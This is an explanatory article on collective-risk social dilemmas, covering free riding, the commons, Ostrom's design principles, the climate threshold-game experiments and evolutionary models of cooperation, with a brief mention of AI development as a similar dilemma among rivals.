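# Collective-risk social dilemmas in climate policy and AI development

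## Why shared dangers are hard to prevent

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group does better by serving their own interest, yet everyone ends up worse off when all do so. In a collective-risk social dilemma, the group faces a disaster that it can avert if its members contribute enough in total. No member can force another to contribute, and if the disaster happens, it harms even those who did. Climate change is the usual example, because a country that cuts its emissions bears the cost at home while the benefit spreads over the whole world. More recently, people have begun to describe artificial intelligence (AI) development in similar terms, because companies and governments say that they would slow down if their rivals did too.

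Much of the theory is older than the debates over climate policy and AI development. Economists and political scientists worked it out by studying subjects such as trade unions, pastures and irrigation canals.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) lists public radio, scientific knowledge and world peace as examples. One person listening to public radio doesn't leave less of it for others, and people who never donate to the station can still listen. Safety from a shared danger is also a public good, so each person has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it.

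Suppose four people have $10 each. Each decides privately how much to put into a common pot, and an organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone puts in everything, the pot of $40 becomes $80 and each person ends with $20. If nobody puts in anything, each ends with $10. But if three people put in everything and one puts in nothing, the pot of $30 becomes $60 and each person gets $15 from it. The free rider also still has the original $10, and so ends with $25 while the other three have $15.

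Each dollar a player contributes becomes two dollars in the pot, but that player gets back only 50 cents. In general, if the organiser multiplies the pot by *m* and shares it equally among *n* players, a contributed dollar is worth *m* dollars to the group and *m*/*n* dollars to the contributor. Whenever *m* is more than 1 but less than *n*, every contribution benefits the group but loses money for the person who makes it.

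A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The only one in this game is for everybody to contribute nothing. This prediction is for players who care only about their own money, but in laboratory versions people tend to contribute something, though the amounts shrink over successive rounds.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

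With two players, the same game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both testified. Here each player starts with $4, and the organiser multiplies the pot by one and a half before splitting it. In each cell, the first number is player A's final amount and the second is player B's.

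| Prisoner's dilemma | B contributes | B keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A keeps the money** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

A does better by keeping the money, whether B contributes (7 against 6) or keeps it too (4 against 3). The same is true for B, so both keep their money and end up with 4, when they could each have had 6 by contributing. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will contribute has just as much reason to hold back.

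Now change one rule, so that the organiser pays out only if both players contribute, and a lone contribution is simply lost.

| Coordination game | B contributes | B keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A keeps the money** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

A player can no longer gain by free riding, because one player's contribution alone produces no benefit. This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one in which both players contribute and one in which neither does. Game theorists often call it the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter should stay if he expects the others to stay, and go after the hare if he doubts them. With the payoffs above, contributing is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is at least two-thirds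 likely to contribute.

Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the incentives. A $2 fine on anyone who keeps the money would be enough, since contributing would then pay better whatever the other player did. The coordination game requires only confidence that the other player will contribute, which might come from a public promise or from seeing others go first. A partial fine can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If the $2 fine falls only on a player who kept the money while the partner paid, the payoff of 7 drops to 5, and mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual refusal. Much of the disagreement about climate treaties is over which game countries are playing and whether a treaty can change it.

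### Group size

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups generally won't organise to pursue a shared interest, although it had been common to assume they would. Suppose a public good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction *F* of that value. That member gains from paying for it alone only if *FV* is greater than *C*. In a group of ten equal members, the good must therefore be worth more than ten times its cost before anyone has that incentive, and in a group of a million it must be worth more than a million times its cost. Even a member who does pay will stop once another dollar of spending brings that member less than a dollar of benefit, although the group as a whole would still gain from it.

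Olson thought that people in a small group will keep contributing because they fear that others would stop if they did. He thought this was false of large groups, where nobody would notice or react to one missing contribution. He quoted David Hume on two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow. They manage it because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, whereas each of a thousand neighbours would try to leave the burden to the rest. In the terms used above, the two neighbours are in a coordination game and the thousand are closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

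On Olson's account, whether a group provides a shared good also depends on how large its largest shares are. A member with far more at stake than the rest may find it worthwhile to provide the good alone, and the small members then get it free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested that it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate part of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. A handful of members may also find it worthwhile to provide the good jointly. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that such members cannot punish the free riders by stopping without hurting themselves. The world has nearly 200 governments, but a few of them are very large, so preventing a shared danger may be less hopeless than their number alone suggests.

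When a group is too big for voluntary contributions to work, Olson saw one solution, which was to attach a private reward or penalty to contributing. He called these selective incentives in his dictionary entry *Collective action* (2008). Some trade unions made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations collected much of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that farmers received from affiliated cooperatives and insurers. Taxes work in the same way, and Olson pointed out that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary payments, despite its citizens' patriotism. It is hard to see why goodwill between countries would pay for a stable climate when patriotism can't pay for a state, and there is no world government to levy a tax.

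### The tragedy of the commons

Fisheries, forests and pastures are common-pool resources, which *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines by two features: it is hard to keep people out, and what one person takes is no longer available to others. Public goods have only the first feature. People can free ride on a common-pool resource both by taking too much and by failing to help maintain it. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without dangerous warming is a common-pool resource that emitters use up, while the stable climate that results from restraint is a public good.

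The best-known account of how such resources fail is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, but everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. For example, suppose ten herders share the land, and one more cow earns its owner $100 but destroys $150 worth of grazing. The owner bears $15 of the damage and comes out $85 ahead, while the group as a whole loses $50. Every herder has the same incentive, so Hardin concluded that they would all keep adding animals until the pasture was ruined for everyone.

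He saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner's share of the harm from untreated waste is smaller than the cost of treating it. Hardin thought that private ownership could rescue a pasture, but since nobody can fence the air, pollution would need coercive laws or taxes. (The pasture was only an illustration. His essay was mainly an argument for limiting people's freedom to have children, a part that has had far fewer followers.)

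### What Ostrom found

Hardin's herders never talk to one another or make rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that did both, and received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

One of her best comparisons comes from Nepal, where farmers built some irrigation systems out of mud, stone and trees, and the government built others with concrete and steel headworks. Ostrom and colleagues report how intensively farmers could crop the land under 97 farmer-owned and 21 government-owned systems, on a scale where 100% means full use of all the land for one season. At the far end of the canals, where water runs short if people upstream take too much, the figure was 237% for the farmers' systems and 182% for the government's. After statistical adjustment for size, slope and other sources of water, the government's systems still delivered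 less water to the far end. Part of the gap may reflect where the government chose to build, since villages weren't randomly assigned to one kind of system. But at Chiregad, the government replaced five farmer-owned systems with one that has never delivered water reliably to more than two of the villages they served.

The same article compares grassland on either side of the borders between Russia, China and Mongolia. About three-quarters of the Russian grassland had degraded under state collectives, as had more than a third of the Chinese grassland, where privatisation had followed collectives. In Mongolia, where herders had kept their traditional shared pastures and seasonal moves, a tenth had degraded. State control and private property, the remedies people usually drew from Hardin, had both done worse than the shared pastures he thought were doomed.

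Hardin's prediction holds in some conditions. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight laboratory subjects tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid badly when overused. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the resource, but the Nash equilibrium was 64. Subjects who could not communicate put in more than 64. They did far better once they could talk, although nothing bound them to their promises. Ostrom and colleagues explain such results by the mix of people in a group. Some always free ride and a few are altruists, but many will cooperate as long as they feel sure that others aren't exploiting them. For those people the commons is in effect a coordination game, so a community can solve most of its problem by giving them that assurance.

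### From villages to states

Ostrom at first hoped to find specific rules that went with success, but found none that worked everywhere. She then looked for broader features that long-lived arrangements shared and failed ones lacked, and in 1990 published eight of them as "design principles". They have held up fairly well. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported the principles.

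Her cases were local, with at most a few thousand users. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) examined whether the list also applies globally and concluded that much of it does, with changes. The right-hand column below draws mostly on his assessment.

| Ostrom's principle | Difficulty between sovereign states |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Makes little sense for the climate or the oceans, which everybody uses |
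| Rules that suit local conditions | One planet has too many conditions to specify, and no authority can enforce rules everywhere |
| Users take part in making the rules | There are billions of users, and those who do the most damage often suffer the least from it |
| Monitors answer to the users | The heaviest users are best placed to measure their use, and have reason to under-report it |
| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated violations | No court or police force stands above the offender |
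| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | The parties have no common legal or political system |
| Outside authorities let users make their own rules | States already have this freedom, and can use it to push costs onto others |
| Several layers of organisation, from local to large | Lower layers can gain by passing the damage on to people outside them |

Clear boundaries are the most obvious thing missing at the global scale, but monitoring and penalties matter more in practice because they assure hesitant cooperators that others are keeping their word. Villagers can monitor a canal by walking along it, but monitoring a global resource has to cover the whole world, as Stern notes, or the harmful activity will move to unmonitored places, a problem known as leakage.

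Global problems pose two further obstacles that villages don't face. First, Ostrom and colleagues point out that international rules bind only governments that agree to them, so a government can hold out for special treatment before it joins. Second, many villages could learn by trial and error at the same time, and one village's mistake damaged only its own pasture. There is only one atmosphere to experiment with, and the carbon dioxide already in it will keep affecting the climate for at least a thousand years.

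Ostrom thought her findings were still relevant to diplomacy. McGinnis and Ostrom (1996), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, argued that the underlying logic is much the same at both scales, and that a global regime which undermines local cooperation is unlikely to last. The logic does seem similar, but the villagers she studied mostly knew each other, could see what their neighbours took, and could easily penalise a cheat. Governments largely lack these advantages. In *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008), Ostrom accepted that effective governance had proved harder to establish globally than locally.

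### How efforts combine

In most of the examples so far, every contribution adds to safety, but this isn't true of all dangers. If three countries put efforts of 5, 3 and 1 into preventing a disaster, the world's protection might equal the total (9), the smallest effort (1) or the largest (5), depending on the danger. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew attention to these differences in 1983, and they change who has a reason to act.

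Greenhouse gas emissions are a total-effort problem, where protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so one country's cuts can substitute for another's, and free riding is most severe in problems of this kind.

Disease eradication is a weakest-link problem, meaning that every country's protection depends on the country that does least. Smallpox remained a threat to every country until the last outbreak ended, in Somalia in 1977. A country that reduces its effort can lower everyone's protection, including its own, while one that does more than the weakest gains little from the extra effort. This resembles a coordination game. Eradication efforts usually fail because some country lacks the means, or because others expect it to fail and stop trying. It can be in rich countries' own interest to fund the weakest country's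 campaign. A danger that any one party could set off by accident has the same structure, since everyone is only as safe as the least careful party.

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, which means that protection depends only on the largest single effort and smaller efforts add nothing. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and it didn't need 190 other governments to do the same. Olson's condition, that one member's share of the benefit should exceed the whole cost, is easy to meet when an impact could devastate a continent. One capable and willing country is enough, although if several are capable, each might wait for another to pay.

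Real dangers can mix these types. Emissions add up, but if the climate has a tipping point, the total effort must be large enough to avoid it, and a contribution may achieve very little if the world still falls just short. Free riding and the need for confidence in others then occur together, and the collective-risk game combines both in a single experiment.

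## The collective-risk game and the effect of the level of risk

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They wanted to know whether people would pay to avert a shared loss, and how much their willingness to pay depended on how likely the loss was.

### The rules

Six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common "climate account". The players are anonymous and cannot talk, but after each round they see what everybody gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, each player keeps what is left of their €40. If it holds less, all six lose their savings with a probability they know from the start. Milinski and colleagues set this probability at 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest. Players never get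 their contributions back. That money was meant to pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

The target is half of the group's €240, so a fair share is €20 per player, or €2 a round.

Four features set the game apart from an ordinary public goods game. Players decide repeatedly before they learn the outcome. They don't get their contributions back if the group fails. They can't be sure what the public good is worth, because the disaster might not happen even if the group fails. Finally, the money they keep for themselves is at risk, whereas a free rider's savings are safe in an ordinary game. The shared pot also pays no profit, so the only reason to contribute is to protect the money players have left.

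### What self-interested players would do

Suppose that players are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average winnings, so a guaranteed €20 is worth the same to them as a 50% chance of €40. Suppose also that each player chooses once how much to give in total, instead of making ten separate choices.

If everyone gives a fair share, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of loss, for an average of €40(1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is 0.5, so the group does better by paying only when the risk is higher than that. In general, prevention is worthwhile for the group when the probability of disaster is greater than the share of its wealth that prevention would cost.

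Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk, even where the group would do better by contributing. If the other five players give nothing, the sixth can't reach €120 even by giving all €40, so any contribution is wasted.

A group that collects exactly €120 can also be in equilibrium. Every contribution is then pivotal, meaning that the group would miss its target without it. A player who gives *x* keeps €40 − *x* for certain. By cutting the contribution at all, that player would cause the group to fail, and might then as well give nothing and expect €40(1 − *p*). Staying in is at least as good only if

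40 − *x* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *x* ≤ 40*p*.

The group is therefore in equilibrium only if nobody gives more than €40*p*. No other total is an equilibrium. If a group collects more than €120, somebody could give less and the group would still reach €120. If it collects less, anyone who gave something would have done better to give nothing.

| Risk of loss | Average winnings if nobody gives | Winnings if everyone gives €20 | Most that a player would give to save the group |
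|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | €4 |

At 10% risk, six players giving €4 each would raise only €24, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. At 50%, the players can just reach the target if each gives exactly €20, but on average they gain nothing by doing so. At 90%, there are many ways of dividing the cost in which no player would gain by changing their contribution. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (2024) therefore classify the game as a coordination game in *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*.

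Selfish players could still fail at 90% risk, for two reasons. The first is disagreement over who pays. If two players gave nothing, the other four could still save the group by giving €30 each. They would keep €10 each, which is more than the €4 they could expect if the group failed. Everyone would like to be one of the two who give nothing. But if a third player also gave nothing, the remaining three would have no selfish reason to save the group, because they would have to give everything they had.

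The other reason is that players are unsure how much the others will give. Suppose a player thinks that the others will either give the remaining €100 or fall so far short that a fair share of €20 makes no difference. Giving the €20 is worthwhile if the chance that the others give €100 is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*. At 90% risk this is one in nine, so a player can be quite pessimistic about the others and still have reason to give. At 60% it is two in three, and at 50% the player would have to be certain. Raising the risk therefore helps even when it is already high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

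### What the first groups did

Milinski and colleagues ran the game with 30 groups of students, ten at each level of risk.

| Risk of loss | Groups that reached €120 | Average collected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | about €118 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | about €92 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | about €73 |

People gave more when the risk was higher, as the theory predicts. But even at 10% risk, they gave far more than selfish players would have. The average player there gave about €12 and had a 90% chance of taking home the remaining €28, for an expected payoff of about €25, compared with €36 for a player in a group that gave nothing. Some may have cared about the advertisement or hoped at first that their group would succeed. At 50% risk, the typical group gave three-quarters of the amount needed to avoid the risk, but was still as likely to lose its remaining money as if it had given nothing.

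At 90% risk, the five groups that failed missed the target by only a few euros on average. In a group that ends with €114, members have €21 each left on average and a one in ten chance of keeping it, which gives an expected value of €2.10. They could have expected €4 each by giving nothing from the start, and would have kept about €20 each if they had contributed another €6 between them. The players in these groups were clearly willing to pay close to a fair share. They would all have been better off if they had reached the target, and no player would then have gained by giving less. This was a failure of coordination, in which each player could hope that somebody else would make the last few payments.

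Contributing late made this more likely. The original groups gave less than the fair €12 a round until late in the game, and the successful ones caught up in the final rounds. Six players can add at most €24 in one round, so a group that waits has little room to correct a mistake.

Ten groups are too few to estimate the success rate at 90% risk precisely. Five successes out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%.

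### Playing the 90% game again

Later runs of the same game have mostly gone better. Members of the original team ran it with eleven more groups. Seven reached the target, and the other four again missed it narrowly.

The most successful repetition took place at a games fair in Barcelona in December 2015, where Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues recruited visitors aged 11 to 73 for *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018). All 24 groups whose members started with €40 each reached the target, as did all the groups with unequal starting sums. They gave more than €12 a round at the beginning and stopped once they had secured the target. Giving early makes coordination easier, since nobody can take the money back out. Once the account holds €100, the players have about €23 each left and can protect that by giving a little over €3 more each.

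It is less clear why these groups gave early when the first ones hadn't. The Barcelona players saw each person's running total on a tablet, which made the group's progress easy to follow. The organisers had also promised to plant trees with the money if the group succeeded. And people who stop to play at a fair may differ from students in a laboratory. Vicens and colleagues didn't test these explanations against one another.

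In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) had students at the University of Nottingham play the game in early 2023, with pounds in place of euros. More than half of the 30 groups reached the target, but their contributions stayed below the fair amount until round 8, much as in the first experiment. The screen did not show the running total, so players had to track it with pen and paper.

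Of the 180 players in these groups, 65 gave less than £20 over the whole game. A player's first-round contribution predicted their final total fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). The number of players giving less than £20 varied by chance from none to five per group, and groups with more of them were more likely to fail. One group with four of them still succeeded because the other two players gave £40 and £28. The player who gave £40 kept nothing, giving more than self-interest could justify even at 90% risk.

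Milinski and Innocenti call the low contributors "extortioners" because their steady refusal leaves the others to either cover the gap or probably lose everything. The label fits the incentives, since covering the gap is usually the better choice. But it includes anyone who gave even £2 less than a fair share, and some of them may have been cautious or have lost count. The match between some players' shortfalls and others' extra payments is not strong evidence of extortion on its own, because the two have to balance in any group that finishes close to £120.

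The same experiment tested whether smaller losses along the way would make people act sooner. In two further sets of 30 groups, all members lost money whenever their group was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. The loss was £1 each time in one set, and rose from £1 to £16 in the other. Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, because the money counted towards the final target. Even so, only 9 groups in the first set and 12 in the second met all four interim targets. Contributions rose before some of the deadlines and fell back afterwards, and about as many groups reached the final target as without the interim losses. If the same holds for the climate, repeated costly floods and heatwaves may not be enough to make reluctant contributors pay.

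### A danger that grows by degrees

In *How well do economic games model collective climate action*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 publications that used economic games to study climate cooperation and found the collective-risk game in 67, more than any other kind. They think it fits treaty negotiations fairly well, because countries pledge to stay below agreed limits, but fits everyday choices about travel or food less well, because people making those choices don't face a known threshold. More than half of the publications used only students as participants. They also mention two studies in which people's cooperation in economic games poorly predicted their spending on real carbon credits.

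One of their concerns is that the game has only two outcomes. A group that contributes €118 is in as much danger as a group that contributes nothing, while a group that contributes €120 is completely safe. Real climate damage is already happening, and it gets worse with more warming.

Members of the original team tried a version in which the risk of loss fell steadily as the account grew, from 90% at €0 to zero at €120. This brings the game back close to an ordinary public goods game, because each euro reduces the risk by three-quarters of a percentage point for all six players, but the giver bears the whole cost. A group earns the most on average by collecting about €113, but if the players are selfish, there is an equilibrium in which each gives only about €4, or €23 in total.

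The eleven groups that played this version collected €87 on average, far more than selfish players would have, but none reached €120. Eleven comparable groups with the sharp threshold averaged almost exactly €120, but narrowly missing it carried a severe penalty. Players facing the gradual risk took home slightly more, about €17 against €12, because their partial contributions gave them partial protection. With so few groups, this difference in winnings could be due to chance.

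### Changing the risk over 28 days

In the original experiment, each group faced one level of risk and played once. Real dangers can come to seem more or less likely over time, and people's habits and expectations may outlast the circumstances that produced them. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues studied this in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (2021), in which 286 people in Spain played online once a day for 28 days in 2018.

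Each day, software shuffled the players into new groups of six, and each player received 100 points. A group had to collect 300 points to avoid the risk of loss, so a fair share was 50 points per player. All players decided at the same time, without seeing the others' choices, so each day was close to the single choice in the analysis above. One set of players faced a 90% risk of loss for the first 14 days and a 60% risk for the remaining 14. Another set faced the two risks in the opposite order.

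Contributing is better for the group at both levels of risk, but 75% of groups reached the target at 90% risk and only 48% did at 60%. The average contributions were much closer, at 52 and 48 points. Each player needed to give 50 points, so this small difference decided whether many groups succeeded. One would also expect this result if doubt about the others is the main obstacle, because at 60% risk a selfish player needs much more confidence in them before giving is worthwhile.

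Szekely and colleagues thought the level of risk also affected how much players gave through social norms. They define a social norm as a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they ought to. Every day the researchers asked players how much they expected the rest of their group to give and how much they thought the group considered right, and paid them for accurate answers. On some days they also asked each player how much they would give in various situations, and used the answers to determine part of the players' earnings.

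| What most of the group does and believes | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Most give less than 50 and think that is enough | 34 |
| Most give at least 50, but don't think one has to | 44 |
| Most give less than 50, but think one should give at least that | 49 |
| Most give at least 50 and think one should | 52 |

The opinions of others had a larger effect than their actions, although opinions do not directly affect anyone's winnings. This makes some sense in a game with a threshold, because players have less need to give when others give generously. About a quarter of the players responded to high contributions by cutting their own slightly. If others give too little but approve of giving more, a player has a gap to fill and a reason to think that filling it is right.

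Norms were stronger at the higher risk. The measure of norm strength combined how much group members agreed in their expectations, how accurate those expectations were and how narrow a range of behaviour they allowed. It averaged 0.80 at 90% risk and 0.72 at 60%, compared with 0.42 for simulated players who answered at random. On the last day, when players could pay to reduce someone else's earnings, they took most from people who had given less than 50.

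The experiment also seemed to show that norms could sustain cooperation after the risk had fallen. Contributions rose at once when the risk went from 60% to 90%, reaching the level of players who had faced 90% from the start, but declined gradually when the risk went from 90% to 60%. On the first day after the risk fell, players still gave 49 points, while those who had spent two weeks at 60% gave 47.

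This result did not hold up when Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the experiment with 293 new players in June 2020, during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. They expected that living through a real shared danger would make people more cooperative, but the overall success rate hardly changed, at 63% compared with 62%. The results for each stage changed more between the two experiments.

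| Stage of the experiment | Groups reaching the target, 2018 | Groups reaching the target, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% risk, first 14 days | 82% | 78% |
| 60% risk, after 14 days at 90% | 47% | 31% |
| 60% risk, first 14 days | 49% | 62% |
| 90% risk, after 14 days at 60% | 67% | 81% |

In 2020, contributions fell to 45 points as soon as the risk dropped to 60%. Players who had only ever faced the 60% risk gave more, 50 points, even though they had not had two weeks of successful cooperation beforehand. Vriens and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had taught the 2020 players to drop precautions once the danger eased, but they had no data to test this.

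The 2018 evidence for lasting norms was never very strong. Szekely and colleagues ran one order of risks in June and the other in September, so the two sets of players may have differed in other ways. Both experiments do support an effect of risk itself. In all four sets of players, success was 18 to 47 percentage points higher at 90% risk than at 60%. Both also found that people gave more when they believed that others thought they should.

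Gavrilets and colleagues later fitted a mathematical model of decisions and beliefs to the data from both years and to data from experiments on a common-pool resource. Across these games, players' own views of the right amount to give or take tended to matter most, and the prospect of higher winnings mattered least. These two motives are hard to distinguish in the collective-risk game, because giving 50 points is the obvious fair choice and also the most profitable one for a player who expects the other five to give 250 in total.

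## How cooperation spreads or collapses, and what sanctions change

Researchers use evolutionary game theory to study whether a habit of contributing would spread through a large population, or survive once free riders appeared. One group playing the collective-risk game once can't show this. Biologists developed the theory to explain how inherited behaviour spreads among animals. When economists and others apply it to people, they replace inheritance with imitation. Players try something, see how others are doing, and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out their best move.

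Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, applied this idea to the collective-risk dilemma. In their model, members of a large population keep meeting in randomly drawn groups of *N*. Each player either contributes a fixed share *c* of their endowment or contributes nothing. If at least *M* players in a group contribute, everybody in it keeps what they have left. If fewer do, they all lose it with probability *r*. The share of the population that contributes, *x*, then changes at the rate

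*x*(1 − *x*) × (average payoff of contributors − average payoff of free riders).

This is the replicator equation. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is zero when everyone behaves alike, because copying others then changes nothing. Contributing spreads when contributors earn more than non-contributors and dies out when they earn less.

### When contributing pays

A player with an endowment of 1 must decide whether to contribute. The contribution is pivotal only if exactly *M* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 players contribute, in which case it removes a risk *r* of losing everything. It is wasted if more of them contribute, because the group is safe anyway, or if fewer do, because the group fails anyway.

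A contribution therefore always costs *c*, and is worth *r* only when it is pivotal. Since groups form at random, the probability of that follows from the binomial distribution, and contributors earn more than free riders when

*r* · C(*N* − 1, *M* − 1) · *x*^(*M*−1) · (1 − *x*)^(*N*−*M*) > *c*,

where C(*N* − 1, *M* − 1) is the number of ways to pick *M* − 1 contributors from the *N* − 1 other players. The left side is the risk multiplied by the chance of being pivotal.

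Within any group, free riders always end up with *c* more than contributors. Contributors can still do better on average across the whole population, because each one makes their own group more likely to be safe.

Suppose that groups have six members, three must contribute, and a contribution costs a tenth of the endowment. The chance of being pivotal is then 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³. It is highest when 40% of the population contributes (in general, when *x* is (*M* − 1)/(*N* − 1)), but even there it is only 0.346. The risk must therefore exceed 0.1/0.346, or about 0.29, for contributing ever to pay. At any lower risk, free riders earn more whatever the share of contributors, and contributing dies out. (The formula charges contributors *c* even when a disaster has already taken everything they had. Correcting this would lower the figure to about 0.26.)

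The group as a whole gains from paying at any risk above 5%, because the three contributions it needs cost only 5% of its wealth. If three particular players knew that the group was relying on them, each would gain by paying at any risk above 10%. The threshold rises to 29% because nobody knows who else will contribute, so some groups get five contributors when they need three, and others get one.

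### Why the starting share matters

When the risk is above the minimum, contributors and free riders earn the same at two values of *x* between 0 and 1. These values are called interior rest points because a population exactly at one of them has no tendency to move. The values below are for groups of six that need three contributors, again with a cost of one tenth.

| Risk of loss | Lower rest point | Upper rest point | Groups that reach the target at the upper point |
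|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% contribute | 46% contribute | 58% |
| 50% | 20% contribute | 63% contribute | 86% |
| 90% | 13% contribute | 72% contribute | 95% |

The lower rest point is a tipping point. Below it, most groups fall so far short that one more contribution seldom changes the outcome, so contributors earn less than free riders and their share shrinks to zero. Above it, one more contribution changes the outcome often enough that contributors earn more, and their share grows until it reaches the upper rest point. Above the upper rest point, most groups have more contributors than they need, so free riders earn more and the share of contributors falls back. At 90% risk, a population that starts with 10% contributors ends up with none, while one that starts with 15% ends up with 72%.

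A higher risk therefore lowers the tipping point and raises the upper rest point, which is the share of contributors who remain in the end. But, as when a group plays only once, no level of risk removes the outcome in which nobody contributes. A target that requires more contributors raises both points, so cooperation is harder to start but more widespread once it has started.

Chance can also carry a population past the tipping point. Santos and Pacheco simulated 50 players who sometimes copied less successful players and occasionally switched strategies at random. When the risk was high, contributors were in the majority most of the time, regardless of how many there were at the start. This makes sense because at 90% risk the tipping point is only about seven of the 50 players, so a few accidental contributors can be enough to pass it.

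### Small groups and large ones

In a group of 20 where ten must contribute, prevention still costs the group 5% of its wealth. But a member's chance of being pivotal is now at most 0.18, so cooperation can persist only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 0.55. When half the group must contribute, the maximum chance of being pivotal falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. In groups of more than about 65, contributing a tenth of one's wealth would not be worthwhile even if disaster were otherwise certain. Olson had reached a similar conclusion about large groups using a different argument.

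Santos and Pacheco inferred that several regional climate agreements might work better than a world summit. But in their model, each group faces its own disaster and can avert it alone. This fits towns building flood defences, but a region that meets its emissions target is still in danger if the rest of the world misses. The result would apply to the climate if a few large emitters could make most of the necessary cuts among themselves. It gives less reason to think that many separate agreements would together cut emissions enough.

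Cooperation did better in populations where some players belonged to many groups and others to only a few, at least when the risk was high. Well-connected players tended to earn more because they belonged to large groups, where three contributors were easy to find. When these players contributed, many others copied them.

### Contributing early or late

This model reduces the game to one decision, whereas players in the original experiment had ten rounds and could watch the account grow. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) restored the multiple rounds in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. Their simulated players could give zero, one or two units in each round, and could base the amount on how much the group had already collected.

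At high risk, the strategy that took over was to give nothing in the first half of the game and a whole fair share in the second. Players who gave steadily from the start lost out to those who waited, because a contribution in round 10 counts as much as one in round 1, and a player who waits learns more about the others before giving any money. Players had to start by round 6 to give their fair share of ten units, since they could give at most two per round. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen added enough interest to the common account, most of the giving moved to the first half.

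The simulated groups reached the target more than 80% of the time at high risk, but they had gone through many generations of selection. Students who waited in the same way often missed the target by a few euros.

In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018) simulated games in which a loss could strike in every round, only in the first, only in the last, or in one unpredictable round. Most simulations had two players and at most four rounds. Waiting did well only if players knew when the loss might come and could remove the risk by contributing enough. Otherwise it was better to contribute early, because early contributions lower the risk in every later round.

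People don't always act on this logic, as the missed interim targets in the Nottingham experiment showed. But an uncertain deadline did change behaviour in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020). Groups of six played for the usual target of 120 units with a 90% risk of loss, but without any mention of the climate. All three versions of the game lasted ten rounds on average.

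| Version | When the game ended | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Known deadline | After round 10 | 12 |
| Low uncertainty | After round 8 or any later round, with a one in three chance each time | 14 |
| High uncertainty | After round 6 or any later round, with a one in five chance each time | 15 |

The less certain the deadline, the more people gave in the first five rounds, but the increase was not enough to offset the danger of running out of time. About two-thirds of the groups succeeded when the deadline was known or had low uncertainty, but fewer did when uncertainty was high. Under high uncertainty, a group that waited for round 10 had a 59% chance of never getting there. To be sure of reaching the target in time, a group had to collect 20 units a round for six rounds, out of a possible 24 a round. Because there were so few groups, the differences in success rates are only rough.

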